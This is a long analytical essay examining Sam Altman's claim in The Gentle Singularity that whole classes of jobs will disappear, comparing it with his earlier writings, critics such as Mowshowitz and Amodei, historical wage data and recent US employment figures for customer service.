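# Sam Altman's line about "whole classes of jobs going away" in The Gentle Singularity

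## What the essay says about jobs

*The Gentle Singularity* is an essay by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. He posted it on his personal blog on 10 June 2025 (Altman, 2025). Most of its nearly 2,000 words are about science, robots and energy. Job loss comes up about halfway through, in part of one sentence. Altman acknowledges there that "whole classes of jobs" will go away, but says the world will grow rich fast enough to consider policies it could not consider before.

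A singularity here means a point at which AI drives change so fast that what follows is hard to foresee. The futurist Ray Kurzweil helped popularise the term with a 2005 book, in which he predicted human-level AI around 2029 and a merging of people and computers around 2045 (Fortune, 2026). Altman calls his version gentle because he thinks it will arrive "bit by bit" and that living through it will probably feel "impressive but manageable".

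Altman argues that progress will be fast because each advance makes the next one easier. AI helps researchers, including those who build AI. He reports hearing from scientists that they are two or three times as productive as before, and he asks what would happen if a decade's research took a year, or a month. Robots could also speed up physical production. People would have to build the first million humanoid robots in the old way, but those robots could then mine minerals, drive trucks and run factories to produce more robots, chip plants and data centres. Once machines build the data centres, he expects the cost of intelligence to fall to near the cost of electricity. He expects this progress to lead to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every field, which he thinks humanity is close to building.

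The paragraph on jobs comes directly after the claim about electricity. It depends on everything before it, because the essay gives no other reason why the world should get so much richer so quickly.

### The paragraph, clause by clause

Altman begins the paragraph by predicting that technological progress will keep accelerating and that people will remain "capable of adapting to almost anything". "Capable" is a modest word, since a population can be capable of adapting while many of its members do badly for years. Altman doesn't say how long adapting will take or how much hardship it will involve. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the claim is true of some changes and false of others. He argues that people can't adapt to losing the resources they need to survive, or adapt enough to compete with something sufficiently more capable than they are.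 The point about competition applies directly to jobs, and Altman can't easily dismiss it because he expects machines that capable.

"There will be very hard parts," Altman writes, and his example is "whole classes of jobs going away". He never defines a class of jobs, but the natural reading is a whole occupation or type of work, such as telephone customer support, rather than individual posts. A small occupation may disappear with little effect on total employment, while a large one may lose half its posts and still exist. Altman's phrase strictly fits only the first case, though the second could do far more harm.

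Altman predicts the job losses firmly, writing that there "will be" hard parts such as whole classes of jobs going away. He hedges elsewhere in the essay, where 2026 will "likely" bring systems that can work out novel insights and 2027 "may" bring robots that can do tasks in the real world. He is less definite about how the jobs will go away. The context suggests displacement, meaning that people lose work because machines now do it, but the sentence doesn't mention the employers who would have to decide on it.

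Altman sets the job losses against a world "getting so much richer so quickly" that new policies become possible. This claim is about total wealth. A support agent whose occupation disappears loses a wage, while the savings from having a machine do the work go first to the firms involved, or to their customers if prices fall. Altman returns to distribution near the end of the essay, where he says he wants superintelligence to be cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in any person, company or country. But that passage concerns access to the technology, and he does not discuss whether cheap access to AI would make up for a lost income.

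Altman writes that greater wealth will mean "we'll be able to seriously entertain new policy ideas". He does not say that anyone will fund or adopt these policies, so, read strictly, the sentence offers people who lose their jobs only a discussion that might lead to compensation. He also assumes that a shortage of wealth has been the obstacle, since he describes the ideas as ones "we never could" entertain before. Political disagreement may have been an obstacle too, and growth might not remove it.

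Altman ends the paragraph with the social contract, the broad terms on which a society shares work, income and security. He thinks people probably won't adopt a new one all at once, but that in a few decades the gradual changes will have "amounted to something big". This slow change fits a little uneasily with the accelerating progress and rapid growth in wealth he describes earlier. If whole occupations disappeared within a few years, the people in them could spend much of their remaining working lives under the old terms. His account allows for such a gap, but he gives no date for the job losses, so we can't tell how long it would last.

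The essay discusses new work only in the following paragraph. "If history is any guide," Altman writes, people will find new things to do and new things to want, and he cites how jobs changed after the industrial revolution. He adds that a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would think many of today's jobs are fake, and he hopes that the jobs of the distant future will look just as fake to people now and feel important to those who do them. An earlier passage on software and art describes work that changes but survives. Altman thinks more people will be able to make both, but that the world wants much more of both, and that experts will probably remain better than novices "as long as they embrace the new tools".

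Mowshowitz rejects the historical comparison. Earlier inventions were tools that gave people new things to do. Altman is describing systems that would outperform people generally, and Mowshowitz argues that an AI would then do the new jobs too. He allows one exception, for activities that only count if a human does them, such as chess games that people watch because both players are human. Altman similarly says that people are "hard-wired to care about other people" and care little about machines. Both accept that some work would stay human, but they disagree about how much paid work of this kind there could be. We can't settle this by looking at the industrial revolution, because no machine of that period could also do the new jobs.

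The argument has four steps: whole classes of jobs disappear, people find new work, wealth grows very quickly, and the wealth makes new policies possible. Altman does not say how much the argument depends on each step. New policy matters less if displaced workers soon find good jobs, and if many of them need it to live on, the new jobs have presumably fallen short. Cheap machine intelligence causes both the job losses and the growth in wealth, but the two need not happen at the same time. AI might become good enough to replace customer support agents well before it makes the world much richer, and Altman's sentence includes nothing that would help them in that case.

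Altman doesn't say which jobs will go, how many, or by when. He also doesn't say which policies he has in mind or who would pay for them, although he had made detailed proposals in earlier years. In *Sam Altman Reveals How Superintelligence Will Transform the 2030s*, an article for the technology site TechRepublic, Jackson (2025) added two details that are not in Altman's sentence. Jackson placed the job losses in the 2030s and suggested that the new policies could include universal basic income, regular cash paid to everyone with no conditions. James Pethokoukis, in *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, reached a similar conclusion about the policy and presented it as a guess.

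Mowshowitz reports that the commentator Matt Yglesias wished Altman and others would name the policies they think people should consider. Mowshowitz imagines an honest Altman answering that the world is not yet rich enough to adopt the policies, and that anyone who names painful trade-offs before they are plainly unavoidable invites attack for no benefit. Mowshowitz considers this a strong argument. It is a reason for Altman to stay vague, but it does not help readers judge whether the policies would work.

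### Amodei's warning and the anxious public

Thirteen days before the essay appeared, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) carried an interview with Dario Amodei, chief executive of the rival AI company Anthropic and a former vice president of research at OpenAI. Amodei warned that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs, in fields such as technology, finance, law and consulting, and that unemployment could reach 10 to 20% within one to five years. He accused AI companies and the government of "sugar-coating" what was coming. He and others feared that employers would first stop advertising new posts, then stop filling vacancies, and then replace their existing staff.

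Amodei's picture is closer to Altman's than their tones suggest, since both combine fast-growing wealth with large job losses. In one scenario Amodei described to Axios, doctors can cure cancer, annual economic growth reaches 10% and the government balances its budget, yet a fifth of people are out of work. But Amodei gave details that Altman's sentence lacks. He named the kind of job, a share, a range of years and a possible policy, a "token tax" that would pass perhaps 3% of AI companies' revenue from the use of their models to the government for redistribution. Those details also made his forecast more likely than Altman's to need revising, and by May 2026 *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) was describing him as "changing the narrative".

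Pethokoukis, who writes the pro-growth newsletter *Faster, Please!*, reads the essay as a reply to this warning. He calls it a "strategically-timed counternarrative" to the fear of a jobs collapse and to sceptical polling. He is referring to a Pew Research Center survey in which 17% of Americans viewed AI positively, against 56% of experts. He thinks Altman acknowledges how large the change will be while trying to calm panic about it, starting with the title. He suggests that people will stop resisting the future if they come to feel that it is inevitable and not threatening.

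The timing fits, and so does the content, since Altman responds to the prospect of mass unemployment by pointing to the industrial revolution. But his motive is still an inference, because he mentions neither Amodei nor any poll, and Pethokoukis only guesses that Altman knew of the Pew figures.

Pethokoukis sympathises with the essay's "gentle" thesis because important technologies have usually taken a while to raise productivity as they moved from the laboratory to the market. But he doubts the timetable, and in 2025 he saw no sign of it in broad economic data, business adoption or financial markets. A similarly slow spread of AI would complicate Altman's sentence, because it would give workers more time but delay the wealth that is supposed to make new policies possible.

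Pethokoukis also writes that Altman "concedes" the loss of jobs. Altman himself presents the lost jobs as an example of the hard parts of a process he welcomes overall, and his essay names no opponent to whom he could be conceding a point. The word "concedes" depends on reading the essay as an answer to Amodei, and it is only as well supported as that reading.

### How readers took the line

Jackson reported on the essay the day after it appeared, under a headline that "whole classes of jobs" would disappear. The article itself was more balanced and included Altman's view that society would adapt and benefit. In *Past the event horizon?*, Kahn (2025) described a social media buzz about a different part of the essay, Altman's opening claim that "the takeoff has started". In AI circles, "takeoff" means the moment when AI begins to improve itself. Some people wondered what new development had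 prompted the claim, and others accused Altman of "shameless hype". Kahn took the essay's title to mean that Altman expects a slow, or at least fairly slow, takeoff.

Mowshowitz makes the broader charge that it is hard not to read much of the essay as a promise of wonders with "no downsides that can't be easily fixed", and as a plea against regulation. Taken literally, the sentence on jobs counts against this reading. Altman predicts the loss of whole classes of jobs without a "may", calls it "very hard", and offers no easy fix. He also warns that a small misalignment, a flaw in an AI system's goals, could do great harm when hundreds of millions of people use the system, and he expects that "some things will go really wrong" even if society adapts well.

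The charge has more force as a complaint about proportion. The part of the sentence about lost jobs is 13 words long, and the reassurance that follows is 29. Altman then spends two paragraphs on new work and better goods, and none on the people whose occupations have disappeared. A reader could fairly call this perfunctory, but the essay does acknowledge a serious downside of AI.

Altman used a harsher phrase about customer support at a Federal Reserve conference, where he said that some areas of work will be "totally, totally gone", as Tom's Guide reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns AI will wipe entire job categories*. That phrase is not in the essay, but the two are easy to confuse because he also told the audience that "entire classes of jobs will go away", which is close to the essay's wording. *'Intelligence too cheap to meter' is AI's next frontier, Sam Altman says* (Lichtenberg,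 2025) dates the talk to 22 July 2025, six weeks after the essay appeared.

---

This note is for the editor and is not part of the section. I left out the TechCrunch and Ars Technica readings (S6, S15). According to the researcher's notes, the tool bars both articles and copies of them, but it's unclear whether that covers these excerpts. I used Mowshowitz's similar charge to test the "all upside" reading instead. If you confirm that we can use the excerpts, I can add both readings to the last part.

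## How his account of job loss changed from 2014 to 2025

Altman had used the phrase "whole classes of jobs" more than eleven years before *The Gentle Singularity*, in a January 2014 blog post called *Technology and Wealth Inequality*. He wrote there that "whole classes of jobs lost are never coming back", referring to jobs that had already gone. He contrasted San Francisco, where the average house cost about a million dollars, with Detroit, where it cost less than a Chevrolet built there. He described cities that had depended on the lost jobs as "in bad shape".

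In 2014, Altman wrote that readers should assume computers would replace "effectively all manufacturing" and most rote work of any kind. He hoped better education would move people into new work. But if nobody could find a new kind of work for billions of people, he wrote, there would be "a new idle class", and the obvious conclusion was that governments would have to give these people money. He does not express a fear of mass idleness in his 2025 essay, The Gentle Singularity.

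### What the industrial revolution proves

Altman has used the industrial revolution both to reassure readers and to warn them. In 2014 he called it a "reason to be optimistic". The steam engine had put many people out of manual jobs, he wrote, "but they found other things to do". The arrival of factories had looked even worse, but people again found new kinds of work. This time he thought there might be "lots more programmers and startups".

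A year later he argued nearly the opposite. In *The Software Revolution*, a post from February 2015, he wrote that jobs grew during the industrial revolution because its machines needed so many people to operate them. He called this "an anomaly" and thought it had misled people, perhaps subconsciously, into believing that technological revolutions are always good for most people's finances. He expected software to "create wealth but destroy jobs", as he thought technology usually does. He also mocked the hope that Uber would create millions of jobs for ever when its own chief executive was talking about self-driving cars.

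By 2023 Altman again found the industrial revolution a reassuring precedent. In Ross Andersen's profile of him for The Atlantic that year, *Does Sam Altman Know What He's Creating?*, he recommended a book of letters and diaries by people who had lived through the arrival of steam engines and power looms. He told Andersen that they had felt much of what people feel now and had made a lot of bad predictions, especially those who feared that human labour would soon be redundant. In the June 2025 essay, he calls job change after the industrial revolution "a good recent example" of people finding new things to do, without mentioning that he once considered it an anomaly.

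In 2015, Altman wrote that the industrial revolution created jobs because early factories needed people to operate the machines. The robots in his 2025 essay would run the factories themselves, so if his 2015 explanation was right, they would not create jobs in the same way. He could answer that most people today don't operate machines, and that new wants created their jobs. That may well be true, but his case would then depend on human workers being needed to meet those wants.

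### What else moved

Throughout these years Altman has said that jobs will disappear and that nobody can say what will replace them. In 2015 he thought the replacements would be so unfamiliar that "meaningful planning is almost impossible". When Andersen asked him in 2023 what the new jobs might look like, he said he didn't know.

Altman has become more confident that new jobs will come. In 2014 he raised the possibility that "we cannot find a new kind of work", and in 2015 he wrote that people would "probably" find new things to do. In his September 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age*, he had "no fear that we'll run out of things to do". On a podcast in January 2025 he said "We always find new jobs" (Fortune, 2025).

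In 2014, Altman's optimism depended on humans still having "the market cornered on new ideas". He wrote that "if really great AI comes along, all bets are off". In the 2025 essay, he writes that "we will be limited by good ideas", and that people with an idea and no team to build it are about to have "their day in the sun". It is a little odd that he still counts on people for the ideas, because he also predicts machines that will have them.

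Altman's statements about how quickly AI will affect jobs have varied. In June 2023, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says A.I. tools are 'very good at doing tasks'* (Mollman, 2023) reported his view that AI was more likely to change people's jobs than to take them, at least in the short term. He was much blunter with Andersen, complaining that a lot of people working on AI pretend that no one will ever be replaced and saying, "Jobs are definitely going to go away, full stop." The two statements are compatible if the first concerns only the next few years. But he also told an audience in Seoul to expect the future to happen "faster than the past". That October, he told a Wall Street Journal conference that society would have to confront the speed of the change and that the people hit hardest would be difficult to win over, according to the newspaper's report, excerpted in Slashdot's *Tech Leaders Say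 AI Will Change What It Means To Have a Job*.

Eleven months later, in *The Intelligence Age*, Altman expected a significant change in labour markets, "good and bad", but thought most jobs would change "more slowly than most people think". McKay partly disagreed in *Conviction and the Path to The Intelligence Age*, arguing that the way knowledge workers do their jobs was already going out of date quickly, even where the work stayed much the same. *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) doesn't give a date or a number for the job losses, though in 2014 and 2015 Altman had worried about work for "billions of people".

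The 2025 essay doesn't mention wages, though Altman's earlier posts did. In 2014 he complained that the real minimum wage had fallen, and he called trying to live on it "atrocious". In 2015 he wrote that "we should stop pretending" software would, by itself, be good for median wages. The median wage is what the worker in the middle earns, and it can stay flat while total wealth grows quickly. The closest the 2025 essay comes to discussing wages is a promise that "we'll all get better stuff". I consider the omission the most serious change, because a reader who remembers the 2015 post will want to know who benefits as the world gets richer.

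Altman wrote the first two posts before OpenAI existed and the later essays while running it. Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024) pointed out that *The Intelligence Age* appeared while OpenAI was reportedly closing an investment round of around $6 billion, which gave him "plenty of incentive" to describe how valuable AI could become. Self-interest may explain some of the more optimistic tone, but it doesn't explain why he spoke more bluntly about job losses in 2023, when he was already chief executive, than he does in *The Gentle Singularity*.

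### Why he expects new work

Altman bases his argument for new work on the claim that human wants have no limit. When machines make one thing cheap, people start wanting something else, so there is always more to produce. He wrote of "limitless human demand" in 2015 and of "new things to want" in 2025.

He then argues that some of what people want is other people, and he calls this a "long-term important and curious advantage over AI". He told Andersen that people would probably always prefer a human for a wide range of jobs, and gave teachers as an example. Andersen found that hard to reconcile with Altman's enthusiasm for AI tutors. Altman also thought people would always have to decide what to do with a computer that can do anything.

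In *The Intelligence Age*, Altman wrote that people a few centuries ago would have seen many of today's jobs as "trifling wastes of time". *The Gentle Singularity* replaces those people with a subsistence farmer who thinks our jobs are fake. The farmer would be wrong to conclude that nobody would pay for such work, so our own failure to imagine future jobs is weak evidence that there won't be any.

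That is a fair reply to the doubt, but it gives no reason to expect the jobs. Limitless wants don't give one either, because they guarantee demand for goods and services, which machines might provide. The argument therefore depends mostly on the preference for people. Altman also tends to promise "things to do", which is less than a promise of paid work, since a retired person also has plenty to do.

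### The "real work" remark

The farmer came up again at OpenAI's developer conference in October 2025. Rowan Cheung, the founder of an AI newsletter, interviewed Altman there and published the conversation as *Sam Altman on Zero-Person AI Companies, Sora, AGI Breakthroughs, and more*. Cheung imagined telling a farmer 50 years ago that the internet would create a billion jobs. He said the internet had created them "out of kind of nothing", whereas AI might affect a billion knowledge workers before any new jobs appeared, and asked whether that worried Altman.

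"Totally," Altman replied. He said the farmer would probably look at "what you do or I do" and say "that's not real work", because farming keeps people alive and modern jobs look like a game to fill the time. His own job felt real to him, he said, and people today might judge future jobs just as harshly. He was willing to bet on "human drives being what they are", but admitted to "some short term worries" about the transition.

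Landymore's *Sam Altman Says If Jobs Gets Wiped Out*, published on the website Futurism, quoted the exchange at length, but its headline suggested that jobs lost to AI may never have been real work. TechRadar's *Worried about AI taking your job?* carried a similar headline. It reported that many people online condemned the remark, while defenders connected it to the anthropologist David Graeber's idea of "bullshit jobs", which many workers secretly believe add little social value. Shein (2025), in *Sam Altman: Jobs in the Intelligence Era Are 'Not Real Work'*, went further and credited Altman with Cheung's phrase about jobs created out of nothing.

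These headlines get the remark wrong. Altman attributes the judgement to an imaginary farmer, and it applies to nearly every modern desk job, including Altman's own, whether or not AI threatens it. Landymore makes a better complaint in the body of his article, where he writes that Altman seems to think this will all "sort itself out somehow". Cheung had asked about the years between losing the old jobs and finding the new ones, but Altman spent most of his answer on whether the new jobs would feel meaningful.

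### If AI can do the new jobs too

In his reply to the essay, Mowshowitz quotes the claim that people can adapt to almost anything, replaces the sentence on whole classes of jobs with an ellipsis, and later resumes the quotation at the social contract. He does not dispute the prediction that jobs will go, but he disputes the recovery because he expects AI to do most of the new jobs as well.

Mowshowitz uses chess to show why working alongside AI may not help for long, which casts doubt on Altman's expectation that experts will stay ahead if they embrace the new tools. After computers overtook people, a person and a computer together could still beat a computer alone for a brief period, but then the person stopped adding anything. Mowshowitz thinks the same is happening in medical diagnosis, where a doctor who rejects the AI's opinion is arguably already making the result worse. He also doubts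 Altman's claim that a farmer from the past would think many modern jobs are fake. That farmer would have known about the luxurious occupations at a king's court and, once over the shock, might sort real jobs from fake ones much as a farmer does today.

Andersen raises a related worry about draft horses, which cars put out of work permanently. The comparison isn't exact because people, unlike horses, have money and votes, so they can pay one another or demand help from a government. But people who lose their wages have less to spend, so this objection holds only if they get income from another source.

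Economists would also reply that comparative advantage will keep people in work. Suppose an hour of computing power earns $1,000 in drug research and $50 answering letters. While computing power is scarce, it makes sense to leave the letters to people, even if the machine writes better ones. Altman gave this some support in 2023, when he told Andersen that computing resources would be by far the most valuable commodity. However, comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a decent wage. Nobody will pay a person much more for a letter than a machine would cost, and Altman expects the cost of machine intelligence to fall to near the cost of electricity. As AI becomes cheaper and more abundant, scarcity protects human pay less.

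That leaves the jobs where people want a human, and neither Altman nor Mowshowitz estimates how many people could work in them. Personal contact alone doesn't protect a job, since Altman expects telephone customer support to disappear.

### The lamplighter

Altman's favourite example of a job nobody misses is the lamplighter, who lit gas street lamps by hand. In *The Intelligence Age*, he wrote that "nobody is looking back at the past, wishing they were a lamplighter" and that a lamplighter who saw today's prosperity would find it unimaginable.

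Hoel (2025) called the lamplighter a particularly bad example in *In the Light of Victory, He Himself Shall Disappear*, published five days before *The Gentle Singularity*. People loved lamplighters. Charles Dickens wrote a play about one, Maria Susanna Cummins made one the rescuer in her bestselling 1854 novel, and parents taught their children to say "God bless the lamplighter!" Robert Louis Stevenson hated the electric light that replaced them and called it "a lamp for a nightmare". Hoel concludes that progress always involves some loss.

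Hoel shows that people felt a loss, but Stevenson mourned the light and the sight of the lamplighter on his rounds and didn't want the job himself. This doesn't refute Altman's claim that nobody today wishes to be a lamplighter. The claim is weak because it takes the view of people living a century later, who got the prosperity, and leaves out the lamplighter who lost his wage. McKay similarly writes that there was unimaginable prosperity around the lamplighter even then, but that lamplighters "just didnt have access to it".

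### Sixty years of British wages

Economic historians can say more about how long such workers might wait. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) compared output per worker in Britain with real wages, which are wages adjusted for prices. The title refers to Friedrich Engels, who described the condition of the English working class in the 1840s.

| Period | Growth in output per worker | Growth in real wages |
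|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | 46% | 12% |
| 1840–1900 | 90% | 123% |

The worst part came between 1800 and 1830, when output per worker grew by 0.63% a year and real wages didn't grow at all. Someone who started work at 15 in 1800 would have been 45 before average wages began to rise. Labour's share of national income fell from about 60% in the late eighteenth century to around half by the middle of the nineteenth, and didn't recover until about 1900.

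Allen's model explains both the early inequality and the later wage growth. New technology raised the demand for capital, such as machines and factories, which was scarce at first. Profits rose, and capital owners saved and invested part of them. Once enough capital had accumulated to meet the technology's needs, wages grew along with productivity. In this model, the early inequality helped finance the later gains, though many of the workers who went without died before those gains arrived.

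Other historians dispute the figures. Allen acknowledges that Gregory Clark finds faster wage growth and slower output growth, which would make workers the winners, but he considers Clark's data no improvement. *Unreal Wages?*, a study of men on annual contracts, argues that the usual method of calculating yearly incomes from daily wages underestimates how many days people worked during the industrial revolution. Crafts, in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, agrees that output per worker grew faster than what workers' pay could buy, but finds that labour's share of income changed little. He advises economists who want an example of labour-saving technology badly damaging that share to look elsewhere. Crafts disputes the explanation for the slow growth in living standards more than the slow growth itself, so his work gives Altman limited support.

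Averages can also obscure what happens to wages in particular trades. In *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) note that real wages for cotton weavers did not rise for decades, even as cotton became one of Britain's largest industries. They argue that automation raises wages only if it comes with new tasks that make workers more productive, or with enough extra hiring in related sectors.

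The British record therefore supports both Altman's claim that people eventually find new work and grow richer and his 2015 warning about wages. A faster build-up of capital could make the next pause shorter than the last. But in Allen's model, the pause ended because additional capital made workers more productive, and robots that run the mines and factories by themselves might not do that.

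## What he has said since, and what has happened to jobs

Altman named no class of jobs in *The Gentle Singularity*. Six weeks later, at the Federal Reserve, Peter Hooper of Deutsche Bank asked him where he expected losses and gains, and Altman described customer support as "totally, totally gone." His reasons, recorded in the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference* (2025), were that an AI support agent answers at once, never transfers the caller, makes no mistakes and can do everything the company's human agents can do. He also said it didn't bother him "at all" that he wasn't talking to a person.

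He thought other occupations would fare better. He said ChatGPT was already a better diagnostician than most doctors, but he still wanted a human doctor and expected doctors' work to go on largely as before. He said programmers had become ten times as productive, and he thought the world wanted a hundred or even a thousand times more software. A programmer might therefore write ten times as much and earn three times as much. On this view, a job's survival depends on whether a machine can do the work, whether customers want a person to do it, and how much more of it they would buy at a lower price.

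In August 2025 Altman told the podcaster Cleo Abram that "some classes of jobs will totally go away", but also that if he were graduating now he would feel like "the luckiest kid in all of history". Lichtenberg (2025) reported in *Sam Altman says Gen Z are the ‘luckiest’ kids in history* that Altman was more worried about a 62-year-old who doesn't want to retrain than about a 22-year-old.

The broadcaster Tucker Carlson asked him in September who would lose their jobs. According to a transcript from The Singju Post (2025), Altman was "confident" that many people who do customer support by phone or computer would lose their jobs, except in cases where the customer needs to know they have reached the right person. He was also confident that nurses would be largely unaffected. He didn't know whether there would be more or fewer programmers in five or ten years.

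When Carlson asked how large the displacement would be, Altman said he had recently heard that about half of all jobs change significantly every 75 years, though he had no idea whether this was true. He expected AI to cause much of that change in a short burst, but thought the rate over the whole period would not be dramatically different from the historical one.

If half of all jobs change significantly over 75 years at a steady pace, about 7% change in a decade. If half of that 75-year change came in a burst lasting one decade, it would affect 25% of jobs, nearly four times as many. That could be very hard on the people working in that decade, even if the 75-year total looked ordinary. But a job can change significantly without disappearing, as programming has, so we can't use the figure to work out how many classes of jobs would go away.

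### "Delighted to be wrong"

On 26 May 2026, Altman spoke by video to a Commonwealth Bank of Australia conference in Sydney. He said he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level white-collar jobs by then, and was "delighted to be wrong about this". He didn't think there would be the "kind of jobs apocalypse" that some AI companies talk about. According to the Reuters report, published in Claims Journal as *OpenAI’s Altman Says AI Unlikely to Lead to ‘Jobs Apocalypse’* (2026), he defended the earlier warnings as honest talk about a real risk and added that "it still may" happen.

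This doesn't withdraw the essay's line about "whole classes of jobs going away." Altman didn't predict a jobs apocalypse there, which would be a collapse in employment across the economy. Several occupations could vanish while total employment held steady. The essay also doesn't contain the forecast he took back, since it gives no date for any job losses and doesn't mention entry-level work.

He did change more than the timing, though, saying he had come to see that many jobs have a human part that AI can't replace. If he is right, some of the jobs he once expected to go will stay, however good the technology becomes. The Next Web's *Sam Altman says an AI jobs apocalypse is unlikely* describes the remarks as an adjustment to "the timing and shape" of the disruption, which seems fair. It also reports that he still expects customer support largely to disappear. The article credits Reuters for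 the remarks, but the Reuters report in Claims Journal doesn't mention customer support, so his 2025 comments on it are a safer source.

His evidence for the human part was his own inbox. He had let an AI answer his Slack and email messages under the label "Sam's AI", then gone back to answering some himself because "we really do care about people". But people who write to Altman usually want a reply from him, while a customer with a billing problem rarely cares whether a person or a machine answers. Altman himself had said at the Federal Reserve that he was happy to deal with a machine. His explanation may help show why many office jobs have survived, but it gives little reason to expect the same for customer support, the one occupation he had named.

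The softer tone may also have commercial reasons. Reuters noted, without suggesting a connection, that OpenAI was preparing to file for a share listing that could value it at $1 trillion. A company preparing to list has reason not to frighten the public. But OpenAI also sells software to employers, some of whom hope to save on staff, so playing down AI's effect on jobs isn't obviously good for its share price. Public hostility is the better supported explanation, because Altman has raised it himself. The Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Says AI Industry Has Failed To Explain Its Benefits* (2026) reports that in August 2026 he criticised the industry for dwelling on extinction and job losses. He wanted it to talk instead about personal freedom, including the chance to start a small business.

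Tangermann (2026), in *Sam Altman Says Even the Power of AI Will Never Lead to*, accuses technology leaders of changing their story, from promising leisure to promising that people will get more done. Tangermann was responding to a July 2026 podcast on which Altman said he didn't expect AI to bring a four-hour working week and thought people would be "much busier" than they had imagined. The charge is weak against Altman, because he had made the same joke at the Federal Reserve a year earlier, when he said he was still waiting for the four-hour week that the industrial revolution had promised.

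By October 2026 Altman had become less positive about young people. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman shares his 'chronic disappointment' in Gen Z* (Fore, 2026) reported his complaint that they were stuck on what "was cool five years ago". He still expected AI to upend jobs, but thought young people who started businesses could benefit. The title of *I think this is a great time to go do the new* (Moore, 2026) quotes the same encouragement. *Sam Altman Says Gen Z Are Lame for Not Worshipping AI* (Landymore, 2026) was more hostile, and reported that he called the disruption of the job market a good thing, whereas his essay had counted lost jobs among the "very hard parts".

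At a summit in India in February 2026, Altman also said that some companies were "AI washing", or blaming AI for layoffs they would have made anyway. He added that AI was starting to displace workers in particular roles, according to The Next Web. His claim about AI washing is plausible, because investors may prefer to hear about new technology than about poor sales, but it is also convenient for OpenAI, which sells the technology. ITPro's *The jobs picture is likely to be very different than we thought* lists Cloudflare, Coinbase and Freshworks among the firms that cited AI for cuts in 2026, and Reuters adds the Commonwealth Bank, Altman's host in Sydney. Such announcements are poor evidence of how many of the jobs AI now does.

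### When is a class of jobs gone?

Employment figures are a better guide. If a class of jobs is going away, the number of people employed in it should be falling towards zero. Slower hiring and changes in what the workers do can both do real harm, but neither is enough to show that the jobs are going away.

By that standard, automation has eliminated very few occupations. In *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, Bessen (2016) checked what had become of the 271 detailed occupations in the 1950 US census by 2010. Many had disappeared, including boarding-house keepers, because people stopped wanting the service, and telegraph operators, because the telegraph became obsolete. Bessen could attribute only one disappearance, that of the elevator operator, largely to automation.

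The reason, he argues, is that machines usually take over only part of a job, and partial automation can even increase employment. During the nineteenth century, machines removed 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth. Cloth became so much cheaper, and people bought so much more of it, that the number of weaving jobs rose. Cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and the number of tellers grew. Once machines do the last 2% too, extra demand no longer creates work for weavers.

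By Bessen's count, AI would eliminate more occupations than sixty years of earlier automation did if it eliminated just two census occupations. This is a demanding test of Altman's prediction. It is also slightly unfair, because Altman wrote only that classes of jobs would go away, and the count leaves out jobs, such as telegraph operator, that disappeared for reasons other than automation. The period Bessen studied also ended before computers could hold a useful conversation. Bessen allowed that future AI might automate whole jobs, though in 2016 he thought this unlikely for more than a few occupations in the near future.

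### Customer service, the test case

Customer service representatives held 2,666,000 US jobs in 2025, a little under 2% of the total, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics guide *Customer Service Representatives*, last updated in August 2026. The bureau expects the number to fall by 5%, to 2,524,100, by 2035.

Recent losses have been much faster than that. The Daily Herald's *US is starting to see heavy job losses in roles exposed to*, a Bloomberg story about the bureau's annual employment survey, reported a fall of 130,180 jobs, or 4.8%, in the year to May 2025. The occupation lost almost as many jobs in that year as the bureau projects it will lose over the next ten. The survey and the projections aren't strictly comparable, but a gap this large suggests the projection may be too cautious.

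Even the faster rate would leave customer service jobs far from "totally, totally gone" for many years. At 4.8% a year, half would be lost in about 14 years and nine-tenths in about 47. Altman expects the fall to speed up, and these figures can't rule that out. The survey ended in May 2025, a few weeks before he published the essay, so it doesn't measure the effect of later AI systems.

The cause is also uncertain. The Bureau of Labor Statistics blames automation, but it includes websites, social media and mobile apps in that term along with newer technology. Bessen wouldn't count all of that as automation. He argues that when a traveller prints a boarding pass at a kiosk, the work has moved from the airline's staff to the traveller, not to a machine. Some of the decline in customer service jobs probably comes from customers doing the work themselves in this way.

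Employers can also shrink this workforce with few layoffs. The bureau expects about 289,500 openings a year, all to replace workers who move to other occupations or stop working. The loss of 130,180 jobs is less than half of one year's openings, so unfilled vacancies could account for all of it. The people hurt most may then be those who are never hired, and layoff counts don't include them.

Some evidence points to weaker hiring. Forrester's *How AI Impacts The Customer Service Job Market* cites data from the job site Indeed showing US customer service postings about 10% below their pre-pandemic level, while postings overall remained above theirs. Goldman Sachs economists, quoted in the Daily Herald, found that openings in the occupations where AI is most likely to substitute for workers had also fallen below pre-pandemic levels, while openings elsewhere had declined more gradually. But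 postings are only advertisements, and firms also post fewer of them when staff stop quitting or when they hired too many people a few years earlier.

Some employers have reconsidered replacing staff with AI. According to ITPro, the research firm Gartner predicted in 2025 that by 2027 half of companies would scale back their plans to replace customer service staff with AI. ITPro also reports that complaints from customers who had to deal with chatbots were rising, so Altman may be unusual in not minding whether a person or an AI answers.

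### Other exposed jobs, and the whole market

Customer service is one of 18 occupations that the bureau has singled out as exposed to AI, meaning that AI could do much of their work. Employment in these occupations, which account for about 10 million jobs, fell by 0.2% in the year to May 2025, while total employment rose by 0.8%. The fall was small in large part because the number of medical secretaries is growing along with the health sector. Employment in the other 17 occupations fell for the second year running, by 1.6%.

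Credit authorisers, checkers and clerks had the steepest decline among the 18 occupations. Their numbers fell by 26.2% between May 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, and May 2025. At that pace the occupation would halve in about seven years, so it is a better candidate for a vanishing class than customer service. But it is much smaller, and software was making credit decisions long before ChatGPT. Radio announcers and disc jockeys had the next steepest decline, at 20.8%, and streaming may explain as much of that as AI does. The bureau describes the 18 as examples where it is reasonable to expect an effect from AI, which is a weaker claim than saying AI caused the losses.

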